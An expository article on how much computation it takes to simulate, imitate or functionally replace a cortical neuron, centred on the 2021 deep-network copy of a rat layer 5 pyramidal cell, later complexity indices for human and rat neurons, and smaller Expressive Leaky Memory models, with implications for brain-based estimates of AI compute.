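# Simulation cost and functional cost of detailed neuron biophysics

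## The argument from complicated neurons to an expensive brain

A neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones through electrical and chemical processes in its membrane, called its biophysics. A computer can simulate these processes in fine detail, but this takes a great deal of calculation. How much calculation it takes to do the neuron's job in the brain is a separate question, and people's answers differ by large factors. The dispute matters for AI because many estimates of the computing power a machine needs to match a person start from the brain.

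The argument sharpened in 2021, when David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, neuroscientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained artificial neural networks to copy one simulated neuron from a rat's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. A good copy needed five to eight layers. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) concludes that such neurons are "potentially computationally much more powerful" than people had assumed. Some readers went further and inferred that the brain's algorithms must take a great deal of computation to run, and so would be hard for AI to match with much less. Others answered that copying a component in detail usually takes far more computation than doing its work.

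### Neurons, artificial units and FLOPs

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to a count cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that take in signals (the dendrites) and a long fibre that carries signals away (the axon). A synapse is the junction where the tip of one neuron's axon meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite, across a very thin gap.

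Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels open, ions rush in and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. Those receptors open channels that push the next neuron's voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). The expected size of the push is the synapse's weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of learning.

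The dispute is about what happens between the synapses and the spike. The simplest model, the point neuron, treats dendrites as just wiring. The cell adds up all its inputs in one place and fires if the total is high enough. In real dendrites, many synapses carry NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage, so two neighbouring synapses that are active together can have an effect very different from the sum of their separate effects. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive thousands of inputs on dendrites like this. To capture what happens in these dendrites, researchers use a compartmental model, which divides the neuron into many small pieces and solves equations for the voltage and currents in each.

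The units of an artificial neural network are much closer to the simple picture. A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant that shifts the threshold, and f might be as simple as "replace negative sums with zero". These units descend from the perceptron of the 1950s, which fired if the weighted sum passed a threshold. Beniaguev objects that the perceptron leaves out interactions among inputs on the dendrites and the timing of the output. A network stacks units in layers, each feeding the next, and a deep network has several layers between input and output.

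A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A unit with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions for each output, or roughly 2,000 FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Carlsmith puts a $10,000 graphics processor from 2020 at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and notes that one well-known image network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Most of the argument over neurons is about the computation needed to run a system, which can be a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it. FLOP counts leave out memory and data transfer speed, which are often the bottleneck in brain modelling.

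### From one neuron to the whole brain

The inference is older than the 2021 experiment. Dettmers (2015) likened a neuron to a convolutional network, the kind of deep network then dominant in image recognition, in a blog post that used the comparison to estimate the brain's computing power. The post concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, was unlikely this century. The 2021 experiment gave the analogy empirical support. Within a month of the paper's publication, St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took it as a sign that people had probably underestimated the computational power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist at Carleton University, wrote in Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) that if each neuron is a deep network, "simulating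 the brain at a biological level will involve staggeringly large computational resources."

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from the experiment to a conclusion about AI has three premises:

1. Copying one cortical neuron takes a deep network.
2. The cost of the copy measures what the neuron contributes to the brain's computation.
3. The brain's algorithms use that contribution in full.

So the brain's algorithms are expensive to run, at something like the cost of one copy multiplied by the number of neurons.

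Davies's sentence, taken literally, depends on little more than the premise about copying. Reproducing a brain at a biological level requires enough computation to copy its neurons, whatever their function. But the article's headline is about why AI lags, and a conclusion about AI depends on all three premises.

The best supported premise is that copying the neuron takes a deep network, but the evidence has limits. The network copied a simulation rather than a real neuron, as Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist then at University College London, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). The article adds that real neurons might be more complex still. The experiment also covered only one of the several hundred kinds of neuron in a brain, a large pyramidal cell. Finally, the result shows only the depth needed with the best method found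 so far. Michael London said that the team tried many architectures and mostly failed, and they published their code in the hope that somebody else would find a shallower network.

The amount of computation needed to copy a neuron is a less reliable guide to what the neuron contributes. London himself warned in Quanta Magazine that the relation between a network's layers and its complexity is not obvious, and the article states that needing 1,000 artificial units to imitate one neuron does not make the neuron 1,000 times as complex. Some of the computation may be needed only because units that sum and threshold are poorly suited to imitating a voltage-dependent dendrite. Simulated neurons might be just as poorly suited to imitating an artificial unit to high precision. If it took many elements of either kind to imitate one of the other, the ratio would be poor evidence that either kind is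 more powerful, but the 2021 experiment only tested artificial units imitating a neuron. The ratio could also change when the target is a whole circuit. Details that a copy of a single cell must get right could have little effect on the joint output of a thousand cells, in which case multiplying the single-cell figure by the number of neurons would overstate the total.

The experiment did not show whether the brain uses everything its neurons can do. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, left it to future work to find out which of these capabilities the brain uses. Segev did call on AI engineers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network, which makes sense only if the extra complexity is useful. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought it an open question whether there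 would be any computational advantage.

There is an evolutionary case for the premise. Beniaguev treats the brain as a piece of engineering and the neuron as a module whose inner workings can be ignored once its inputs and outputs are known. On that view, evolution built the rest of the brain on the neuron's input-output behaviour, so it would be odd if most of that behaviour went unused. But the same discussion also supports a reply. Beniaguev observes that engineers who strictly separate modules give up the greater efficiency that designing the parts jointly would always allow. They accept the loss because each part can then be improved separately. If evolution made the same trade-off, the brain may well work wastefully, and a designer free to ignore the boundaries between neurons could do the same work with fewer resources.

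### Three costs

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, "cost", for three quantities. A sand-filled egg timer has all three.

The *simulation cost* of a system is the computation it takes to reproduce its physical processes step by step. For a sand timer, that means tracking the position and speed of every grain as it falls and collides.

The *imitation cost* of a component is the least computation that any known model needs to give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of how the model works inside. For an hourglass, someone could fit a formula that uses the tilt of the glass, the dampness of the sand and any knocks to calculate exactly when the last grain drops.

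The *functional cost* is the computation it takes to do the component's job in the larger system, by any method. A cook who needs to know when three minutes are up can use a counter that adds one every second, which takes 180 additions.

The formula takes far less computation than tracking the grains, but it is far more complicated than the counter because it reproduces effects the cook doesn't want, such as the timer's slowness in damp weather.

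For one component and one standard of accuracy, functional cost cannot exceed imitation cost, and imitation cost cannot exceed simulation cost. This is because an accurate simulation gives the right outputs, so it is also an imitation, and an accurate imitation can take the component's place, so it is also a way of doing the job. The gaps are enormous for the timer, but for a telephone directory, imitation cost and functional cost are nearly equal because every entry matters to somebody.

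Learning complicates the case of neurons. Beniaguev writes a neuron's behaviour as y = f(x, w), where x is the incoming spikes, y the outgoing spikes and w internal settings such as synaptic weights, and adds that a full description also needs a second function for how the neuron's activity changes w. The 2021 network copied only f, for one fixed w. A neuron in a living brain also changes its w, so imitating it could take more computation than imitating a neuron whose w is fixed.

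The 2021 experiment measured an imitation cost, so the best-known reply to the inference doesn't fully answer it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. That comparison works against simulation cost. But the 2021 network didn't model ion channels or solve equations for currents in the dendrites. It predicted output spikes and the voltage at the cell body from input spikes, and it ran about 2,000 times faster than the physical simulation, according to Nautilus. Even without the physics, it still had five to eight layers. The reply must therefore also show that much of the input-output behaviour is unneeded.

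This complexity could be unneeded for several reasons. The team trained the network on random inputs, and a working brain may never produce most of those patterns. A spike a millisecond early may not affect anything downstream. Some behaviour may exist only to compensate for the limits of living cells. Byrnes, for example, suspects that the cerebellum is largely a workaround for how slowly neurons carry signals. These are all guesses until someone checks them against what neurons do in real circuits.

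Even good data about the brain would not determine the functional cost. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work. Carlsmith also distinguishes several meanings of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. One is functional cost, the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Another also requires the machine to work in a brain-like way. A third adds that realistic training and engineering must be able to find the machine. This requirement deserves more attention than it gets, because an efficient method saves no computation if nobody discovers it.

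With so little direct evidence, conclusions depend heavily on the starting assumption. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith had the impression that some start from a simple neuron model and want a strong reason to add anything to it, while others start from the full biophysics and want a strong reason to leave anything out. A neuron that needs a deep network to copy it is roughly what the second group would expect. It seems to challenge the first group's view, but only if the extra behaviour contributes to the brain's function.

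### What depends on the answer

If reproducing the brain's function takes little computation, human-level learning can run on much less than a neuron-by-neuron copy would need, and AI software has more room to improve on existing hardware. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, after people have refined the method for a few years, one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with John von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed. That is one person's guess, and Byrnes lists reasons why it might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Still, it is very far from Dettmers's conclusion, though both started from estimates of what the brain computes.

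If machines could learn the way people do, those that took little computation to run would also take little to train. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes only about 20 times the computation that the adult's brain then uses in a year of work. By contrast, an estimate for artificial systems, extrapolated from language models, put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million.

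The amount of computing power that human-level AI needs bears fairly directly on regulation. Governments can find and monitor a system that runs only on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, but they have little hope of doing so if it can run on a machine from a computer shop. Some people also hope to limit the world's stock of spare computing power before the key algorithms arrive, so that the resulting systems spread more slowly. Byrnes thinks it is already too late for that if the brain's function needs as little computing power as it seems to. Some people who expect that human-level AI will never come base their case on the impossible amounts of computing and electricity it would supposedly need, and they count the claim that each neuron takes a lot of computing power as important evidence.

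## A deep network trained to copy one simulated cortical neuron

The strength of the 2021 experiment as evidence about the brain depends on what the team copied and how closely they required the copy to match. Beniaguev's thesis reprints the published paper, including its methods.

### The cell and its random input

The target was a compartmental model that Hay and colleagues published in 2011. It represents a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, and its shape comes from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real cell. Short dendrites surround the cell body, and one long trunk, the apical dendrite, extends towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft. The model divides the cell into 639 compartments. Each dendritic compartment contains 12 types of ion channel, and the apical trunk can produce slow calcium spikes in addition to the ordinary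 spikes that the cell sends down its axon.

The team placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, for a total of about 1,278 inputs. The excitatory synapses had AMPA receptors, which open briefly regardless of voltage, as well as NMDA receptors. Each synapse received its own random train of spikes, at a rate that drifted up and down during each six-second run. The team estimated that the total input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The cell fired about once a second in response. The team generated more than 200 hours of this activity, in simulated time.

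### Training and scoring the copy

They divided time into one-millisecond bins. A spike lasts about that long, so each bin holds either one spike or none. For each bin, the network had to predict the probability of an output spike and the voltage at the cell body, using only the input spikes up to that moment.

The copy was a temporal convolutional network. Each channel in its first layer applies a fixed set of weights to a short window of recent input and produces one number per millisecond. Each later layer does the same to the numbers from the layer below, so every added layer lets the network use input from further back. Training adjusted all the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the simulated cell's, using a combined measure of spike and voltage errors. The team then tested each network on runs not used in training. Fitting all the networks in the study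 took the equivalent of 3.4 years on one graphics processor.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen bin with a spike a higher value than a randomly chosen bin without one. A copy can have a high AUC without reproducing the spike train exactly, because the cell leaves about 999 bins empty for each one with a spike. To turn probabilities into spikes, the team chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2% of the empty bins. This is about two false alarms a second, for a cell that fires once a second. Many of them may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as both a miss and a false alarm, and the predicted and true spikes did line up closely in time.

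### From one hidden unit to seven layers

The team first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, the standard point neuron, with 100 synapses, to check that it would find a simple answer where one exists. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) copied the neuron very well. The unit's weights faded with the age of the input at the same rate as the neuron's membrane voltage, so the training had recovered the neuron's rule.

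The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. The team tried many fully connected networks, both wide and deep, without finding a good fit. The first network that satisfied them had seven layers of 128 channels and used the last 153 milliseconds of input.

| Target | Network | AUC for spikes | Voltage variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit, 80 ms of input | 0.997 | 79.8% |
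| Full layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 channels, 153 ms | 0.991 | 94.6% |
| Full layer 5 cell | 1 layer of 128 units, 43 ms | 0.977 | – |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units, 43 ms | 0.991 | 95.0% |

The figure of five to eight layers comes from a wider search, in which the team trained 137 networks of different depths, widths and input windows, 75 of them on the full cell. They counted a network as a good approximation if its AUC passed 0.9910, just below the seven-layer network's 0.9911. The networks that passed on the full cell had five to eight layers. Beniaguev notes that another cut-off would change the details but not the trend. But the best one-layer network still reached 0.977, so the extra layers raised the AUC by about 0.014. Whether that difference matters to a brain depends on how much the spikes that the shallow network gets wrong affect downstream cells,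 and the experiment didn't include any.

Removing the NMDA receptors made the cell far easier to copy. The team raised the input rates to make up for the lost current, so the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer then copied it as well as the seven-layer network had copied the full cell. One hidden unit was still too few, so the other mechanisms in the dendrites also make the cell harder to copy.

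They also trained a network to copy a single branch of a different cell, a pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3 of a mouse's visual cortex, with nine synapses along the branch. One hidden layer of four units was enough to predict the voltage that the branch produced at the cell body. One of the four units responded most to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Branco and colleagues had earlier found that such a branch responds differently to the same nine inputs in different orders, and had proposed a simple index to predict the response. The index's predictions correlated with the peak voltage at 0.86 and the network's at 0.99, even though the network was trained on random patterns, in which the inputs almost never arrived in order along the branch.

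### Why NMDA receptors make the cell hard to copy

At a neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions block most of the NMDA receptors' channels. A rise in voltage drives the magnesium out. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a later study from the same laboratory, give the standard formula for the fraction of the current that gets through:

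B = 1 / (1 + (M / 3.57) × e^(−γV))

Here V is the local voltage in millivolts, M is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre and γ sets how steeply the block depends on voltage. With M = 1 and the 2021 value of γ, 0.08, B is about 0.013 at −70 millivolts, 0.13 at −40 and 0.42 at −20. A synapse therefore has about ten times as much of its NMDA conductance available when its neighbours have raised the voltage from −70 to −40. Its current raises the voltage further, which opens more channels nearby. If enough synapses are active together, the branch can produce a local surge called an NMDA spike.

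The current also decays slowly, over 70 milliseconds in the 2021 simulations compared with 3 for the AMPA current. The effect of an input therefore depends on which other inputs arrived nearby during the previous several tens of milliseconds.

Without NMDA receptors, each input has roughly the same effect however active its neighbours are, and a single layer of weighted sums comes close to copying the cell. With them, a copy has to compute how active each stretch of dendrite has been, scale each new input accordingly, and then combine stretches that also affect one another. Several layers suit this calculation because it has several steps. This is an interpretation, since the team did not match particular layers to particular steps, but other tests fit it. Restricting the synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree made the cell easier to copy, and even a small increase in NMDA conductance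 made it noticeably harder. The receptors also give the distant tuft more influence on the cell's output. In the copies of the cell without them, the weights on inputs to the tuft were close to zero.

The cell without NMDA receptors still had 12 types of ion channel in every dendritic compartment and still produced calcium spikes. Simulating it takes almost as much computation as simulating the full cell, yet a one-layer network can copy its input-output behaviour. The computation needed to simulate a neuron is therefore a poor guide, when used alone, to what the neuron contributes.

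### What the copy costs to run

The number of layers got most of the attention, but an estimate of computing power needs the number of operations. The architecture allows a good approximation. Suppose that the first layer's window is k milliseconds long. The layer then has 1,278 × 128 × k weights. Each later layer with a window of m milliseconds extends the network's reach by m − 1, so for the total to come to 153, the six later windows must add up to 159 − k. Each of those layers connects 128 channels to 128 channels, which gives

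weights ≈ 1,278 × 128 × k + 128 × 128 × (159 − k).

The team made the first window longer than the others. At k = 50, the first layer has about 8.2 million weights and the other six have 1.8 million combined, for a total of 10 million. The total would be about 6 million if all seven windows were equal and about 25 million if the first covered all 153 milliseconds, so 10 million is a reasonable round figure. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues released networks of the same family that have only three layers but take up 59 megabytes each, or about 15 million weights at four bytes a weight.

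To run in real time, the network uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, and keeps the results of earlier milliseconds for reuse. The cost per cell is therefore

10⁷ weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 per second = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The $10,000 graphics processor that Carlsmith put at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could run about 5,000 such copies if it worked at its full rate.

Most of the computation is in the first layer, which reads every input. The one-layer copy of the cell without NMDA receptors has 1,278 × 43 × 128 weights, about 7 million, so the seven-layer network takes only about 40% more operations. But this comparison depends heavily on how the program is written. About 16 input spikes arrive per millisecond, so roughly 99% of the numbers going into the first layer are zeros. A program that skipped the zeros would get exactly the same output from the seven-layer network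 at about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a fifth of the original figure. Computation for the one-layer network would fall much further, and the seven-layer network would then take some tens of times as many operations.

The copy ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model, but Beniaguev attributes part of that speed-up to graphics processors, which are extremely good at the arithmetic of neural networks. The team made no systematic comparison across hardware or software. Multiplying the copy's FLOP/s by 2,000, which gives 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the computation the simulation needs. A rough count gives a much lower figure. The simulation has 639 × 12, or about 7,700, sets of channels. If the simulator updates each set 40 times per millisecond, a common setting, and an update takes 50 operations, which is a guess, the total is about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, close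 to what the copy needs. On these assumptions, nearly all of the speed-up would come from the hardware, and the paper would be wrong to describe the copy as several orders of magnitude less computationally intensive than the simulation. The copy was a tool for measuring complexity, and nobody had tried hard to reduce the computation it needs.

### What the experiment leaves open

Beniaguev calls the size of the network only "an upper bound of the true computational complexity", and the team tried only two families of network. In an earlier version of the paper, *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) said that a "much smaller" network might be enough. The published version drops "much" and adds that the bound may be fairly tight, because the method did find a tiny network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. This is weak evidence, since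 an integrate-and-fire neuron works almost exactly as an artificial unit does, so a near-perfect match was available. It doesn't show how close the training comes to the smallest network when the target is unlike the units. Other researchers have since found smaller models of the same cell.

The network was trained to copy a simulated neuron that received random input. Beniaguev and colleagues described the neuron as "bombarded with random meaningless input", and contrasted this with making it compute something useful. The neuron had no task, so none of its spikes was right or wrong. The network had to reproduce them all, including any that would make no difference to an animal.

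The team checked whether the copy worked only for the kind of input in its training data. They ran 2,688 new simulations in which they activated only some clusters of synapses, often in synchronised waves and often with no inhibition. The seven-layer network stayed close to the simulated cell without retraining, and deeper networks handled the new patterns better than shallow ones. So the copy had learned something general about the cell, and depth helped with more than random input. But the experimenters invented these test patterns too. A copy that only had to handle the patterns that occur in a living rat might be smaller, or it might have to be larger if real input is clustered in ways that set off many NMDA spikes.

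### Ranking human and rat neurons

Aizenbud and colleagues later turned the method round. They kept the network fixed, at three layers of 128 channels, and measured how badly it copied each of 24 simulated pyramidal cells, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. Their functional complexity index is

FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2.

A cell that the network copies with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, and one with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1. The team adjusted the input so that every cell fired about once a second. The human cells had an average score of 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. PNAS published the work in July 2026.

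The gap between the species looks reliable within this set of models. Every human cell scored above every rat cell, and the order stayed almost the same when the team tried networks of two and seven layers on some of the cells. Smaller differences are less reliable. In the released results, one rat layer 5 cell scored 0.25 or 0.31 depending on the network's random starting weights. That spread is larger than the average difference between layer 5 and layer 2/3 in rats, which the preprint reports as significant.

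The index magnifies small differences in AUC, and its averages convert back to about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. By the 2021 standard of 0.9910, three layers were enough to copy all 24 cells well, human and rat. One rat cell came from the Hay model, and three layers copied it with an AUC of about 0.997, although the full Hay cell had needed at least five layers to pass 0.991 in 2021. The main difference is probably that the later models had no voltage-dependent channels in their dendrites apart from the NMDA receptors. The synapse settings and input rates also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the depth needed to copy a cortical neuron clearly depends a good deal on how the neuron is modeled.

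The human lead also depends on such choices. The best single predictor of a cell's score was the surface area of its dendrites, which accounted for 74% of the variation. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank but remained detectable. Human synapses in the models had a larger conductance and a steeper response to voltage, and either property alone raised the scores only slightly. These settings come from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal and colleagues, 2018). However, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons are less able than rodent neurons to generate NMDA spikes, and attributed this to the wider dendrites of human cells. The models also gave the membranes of both species the same capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni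 and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that puts the human value in layers 2 and 3 at about half the rodent value. If that measurement is right, human cells respond faster than the models assume, which could raise or lower their scores.

Suppose the ranking is still right, and a human neuron is harder to imitate. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, infer that its input-output behaviour is more complex. This is a fair inference, since the index measures roughly that. Steigman (2026), announcing the result for the Hebrew University, goes further, saying that the harder a neuron is to imitate, "the more computationally powerful that neuron is", and suggesting that this may partly explain human intelligence.

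The difficulty of imitating a component can overstate or understate both how much it computes and how useful it is. A good cipher, which scrambles a message with a secret key, needs only a modest number of operations for each output. But a network trained on examples of its inputs and outputs would do no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. The cipher's index would be about 1.35, far above that of any neuron in the study, yet a brain would gain nothing from having its signals scrambled. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, is so simple that one artificial unit copies it perfectly, but engineers can build an entire computer out of NAND gates.

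There are better reasons to think that neurons' complexity could be useful. Eyal and colleagues proposed a different index, the largest number of NMDA spikes that a cell can produce at once without the spikes interfering with one another. According to Shapira and colleagues, this number is about 25 for human layer 2/3 cells and 14 for rat ones. A cell with more independent parts can respond separately to more combinations of inputs, so this count is closer to a measure of what the cell could do. But it relies on the same disputed properties of human synapses. It also doesn't show whether the cortex uses those parts, or whether a larger number of simpler cells could do as well.

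Size complicates the ranking further. In these simulations a larger cell had more synapses, one of each type for every micrometre of dendrite, so the same three-layer network had to handle more inputs. This may account for some of the human lead. A neuron with more inputs may well do more for the brain, but the extra work could be mostly additional summing, which takes little computation. The index cannot distinguish that summing from the kind of interaction between inputs that made the 2021 cell hard to copy. To find out whether the cells that are harder to copy do more, researchers would have to put them into a circuit that performs a task, replace them with simpler ones and measure how much worse the circuit performs.

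## Smaller models that copy the same neuron

The seven-layer network had about 10 million weights, but much of that size came from the kind of network the team chose. A temporal convolutional network has no memory, so to take account of a spike that arrived 100 milliseconds ago, it has to read that spike again through weights specific to that delay. A dendrite doesn't have to, because the spike has already changed its voltage and the state of its channels. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, thought a model with its own memory would be better suited to copying a neuron. Their model copies the same simulated cell at least as accurately as the 2021 network, with about 8,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

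### The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron

The model, ELM for short, moves forward in steps of one millisecond. At each step t it computes

sₜ = κₛ sₜ₋₁ + wₛ xₜ

Δmₜ = tanh(MLP(sₜ, κₘ mₜ₋₁))

mₜ = κₘ mₜ₋₁ + λ (1 − κₘ) Δmₜ

yₜ = W mₜ

The first line describes the synapses. x lists the 1,278 inputs, with 1 for an excitatory spike, −1 for an inhibitory one and 0 for silence. Each spike, scaled by its synapse's weight wₛ, adds to that synapse's trace s, which then fades. A fading factor κ equals e^(−1/τ), where τ is the number of milliseconds a quantity takes to shrink to 37% of its value. Every synapse has a τ of 5, so its trace loses 18% each millisecond.

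The memory units m represent whatever a real neuron carries over from one moment to the next, such as the voltage in different places or the concentration of calcium. The model doesn't tie any unit to a particular quantity, and training sets how fast each unit fades. MLP is a small multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, and it corresponds to the dendritic tree. It takes the traces and the faded memories as input and computes a change to each memory, which tanh limits to between −1 and 1. Because the MLP receives the memories as well as the new input, the same spike can have a large effect in one state and a small one in another, as in a dendrite with NMDA receptors. The third line fades the memories and adds the change, and λ, set to 10, makes them take in new information faster than they lose old information. A weighted sum of the memories then predicts the spike and the voltage.

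With 20 memory units, the model has about 53,000 parameters, and about 52,000 of them are weights into the MLP's hidden layer. That layer has 40 units, each of which receives 1,278 traces and 20 memories. A second version, Branch-ELM, first sums the traces in 45 groups of 100 neighbouring synapses and passes the 45 sums to the MLP instead of the individual traces. The groups imitate dendritic branches and overlap, so each input belongs to three or four of them.

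| Model | Parameters | FLOP per half-second sample | FLOP/s | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 convolutional network | about 10 million | about 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.991 |
| LSTM, 50 hidden units | 265,900 | 266 million | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 0.9913 |
| ELM, 20 memory units | 52,920 | 55.4 million | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 0.9918 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,104 | 18.3 million | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 0.9924 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units, 65 synapses per branch | 5,329 | – | – | 0.9915 |
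| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | – | – | 0.9117 |

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at every step. It had no special resemblance to a neuron, but it needed only a fortieth of the parameters of the 2021 network. Most of the remaining saving came from grouping the synapses by branch, which requires knowing the cell's anatomy. The order of the inputs in the data reflects that anatomy, because neighbouring inputs usually sit next to each other on the dendrite. When Spieler and colleagues ignored this order, the fit got worse.

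The number of layers needed also depends on the model used to copy the neuron. A model without memory needs five to eight. The ELM has a single hidden layer, but it reuses that layer every millisecond and feeds the result back, so the effect of one spike can pass through it a hundred times.

Copying the cell still takes some complexity, even with a different kind of model. The ELM needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than the one or two variables of a typical simple neuron model, and it did much worse without its hidden layer. The integrate-and-fire neuron's error in predicting the voltage was about three and a half times that of the 5,329-parameter model. This comparison may be a little unfair, since Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted integrate-and-fire neurons never reached their firing threshold. But an ELM with one memory unit and no hidden layer, which has no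 such threshold, reached only 0.9255.

### What the small copies cost to run

Spieler and colleagues report operations per sample, with each sample lasting 500 steps of one millisecond. The reported 55 million operations for the ELM are consistent with this, since two operations for each of its 52,920 parameters at each of 500 steps come to 53 million. Branch-ELM uses 18.27 million operations per half-second sample, or 3.7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, about 550 times less than the 2021 network.

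Grouping the synapses cut the number of parameters by a factor of 6.5 but the number of operations only by a factor of 3. It removed most of the MLP's weights, but it also raised the number of synapses from 1,278 to 4,500 because the groups overlap. Each millisecond, the program decays, weights and sums a trace for every synapse, whether or not a spike arrives, which takes about 30,000 of the 36,500 operations in each step.

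Nearly all of that work is avoidable. The synapses share one rate of decay, and the model simply adds their traces together before any nonlinear step. Each of the 40 hidden units could therefore keep a single fading total, to which each arriving spike adds one number, and the output would be exactly the same. With about 16 spikes per millisecond, this would take around 700 operations each millisecond and the rest of the model about 3,500, for a total of roughly 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. The 2021 network needs about a thousand times as many, 4 × 10⁹, if it also skips the silent inputs. The grouping would then reduce only the number of parameters, not the number of operations. Spieler and colleagues mention that a better implementation could reduce the count, but they don't work one out.

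These figures also separate the compute needed to simulate the neuron from the compute needed to imitate it much more clearly than the 2021 network did. A rough count put the compartmental model at 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, close to what the convolutional copy needed. The ELM needs about 140 times less than the compartmental model, and Branch-ELM about 400 times less. With the fading totals, either would need nearly 4,000 times less. These figures exclude the compute needed to fit the copy. Someone must first run the detailed simulation to produce the training data, and a cell with different synaptic weights would need a new fit.

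The figures also assume one standard of accuracy. In the ELM family the AUC levels off at about 0.993, even with 300,000 parameters, so Beniaguev's threshold of 0.991 is close to the best these models achieve. Their voltage predictions can still improve. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) fitted ELM neurons of many sizes to the same cell and found that the reducible error fell as a power of the number of parameters over a hundredfold range, with no size at which the copy was suddenly complete.

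Unlike the simulated cell, a real neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same input is repeated, and this variation partly determines how exact a copy needs to be. If the neuron's response varies by a millisecond from trial to trial, there is little point in spending extra computation to get the copy's timing right to within a tenth of a millisecond. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a copy that produces a range of responses. Near the firing threshold, where the same current sometimes triggers a spike and sometimes doesn't, this copy reproduces both outcomes, while a deterministic copy can give only one.

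### Long tasks for a single ELM neuron

Spieler and colleagues also trained the ELM on practical tasks. In one, the task is to add two spoken digits, which a model of the inner ear converts into spikes on 700 channels. A single ELM neuron with 100 memory units got 82% right at a resolution of two milliseconds. An LSTM with five times as many parameters got 10%, the same as always answering nine. The LSTM did better with coarser time steps, but never above 67%. A network of 500 integrate-and-fire neurons did no better than 10% at any resolution they tried.

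They then tested the ELM on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs. In the hardest, Pathfinder-X, the model receives a picture as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two dots. The ELM got 77% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard transformer with six times as many parameters failed to learn the task. Architectures built for long sequences did better than the ELM, at 88% and 98%. The ELM scored 50% on classifying ordinary images, and the best of these architectures scored 90%.

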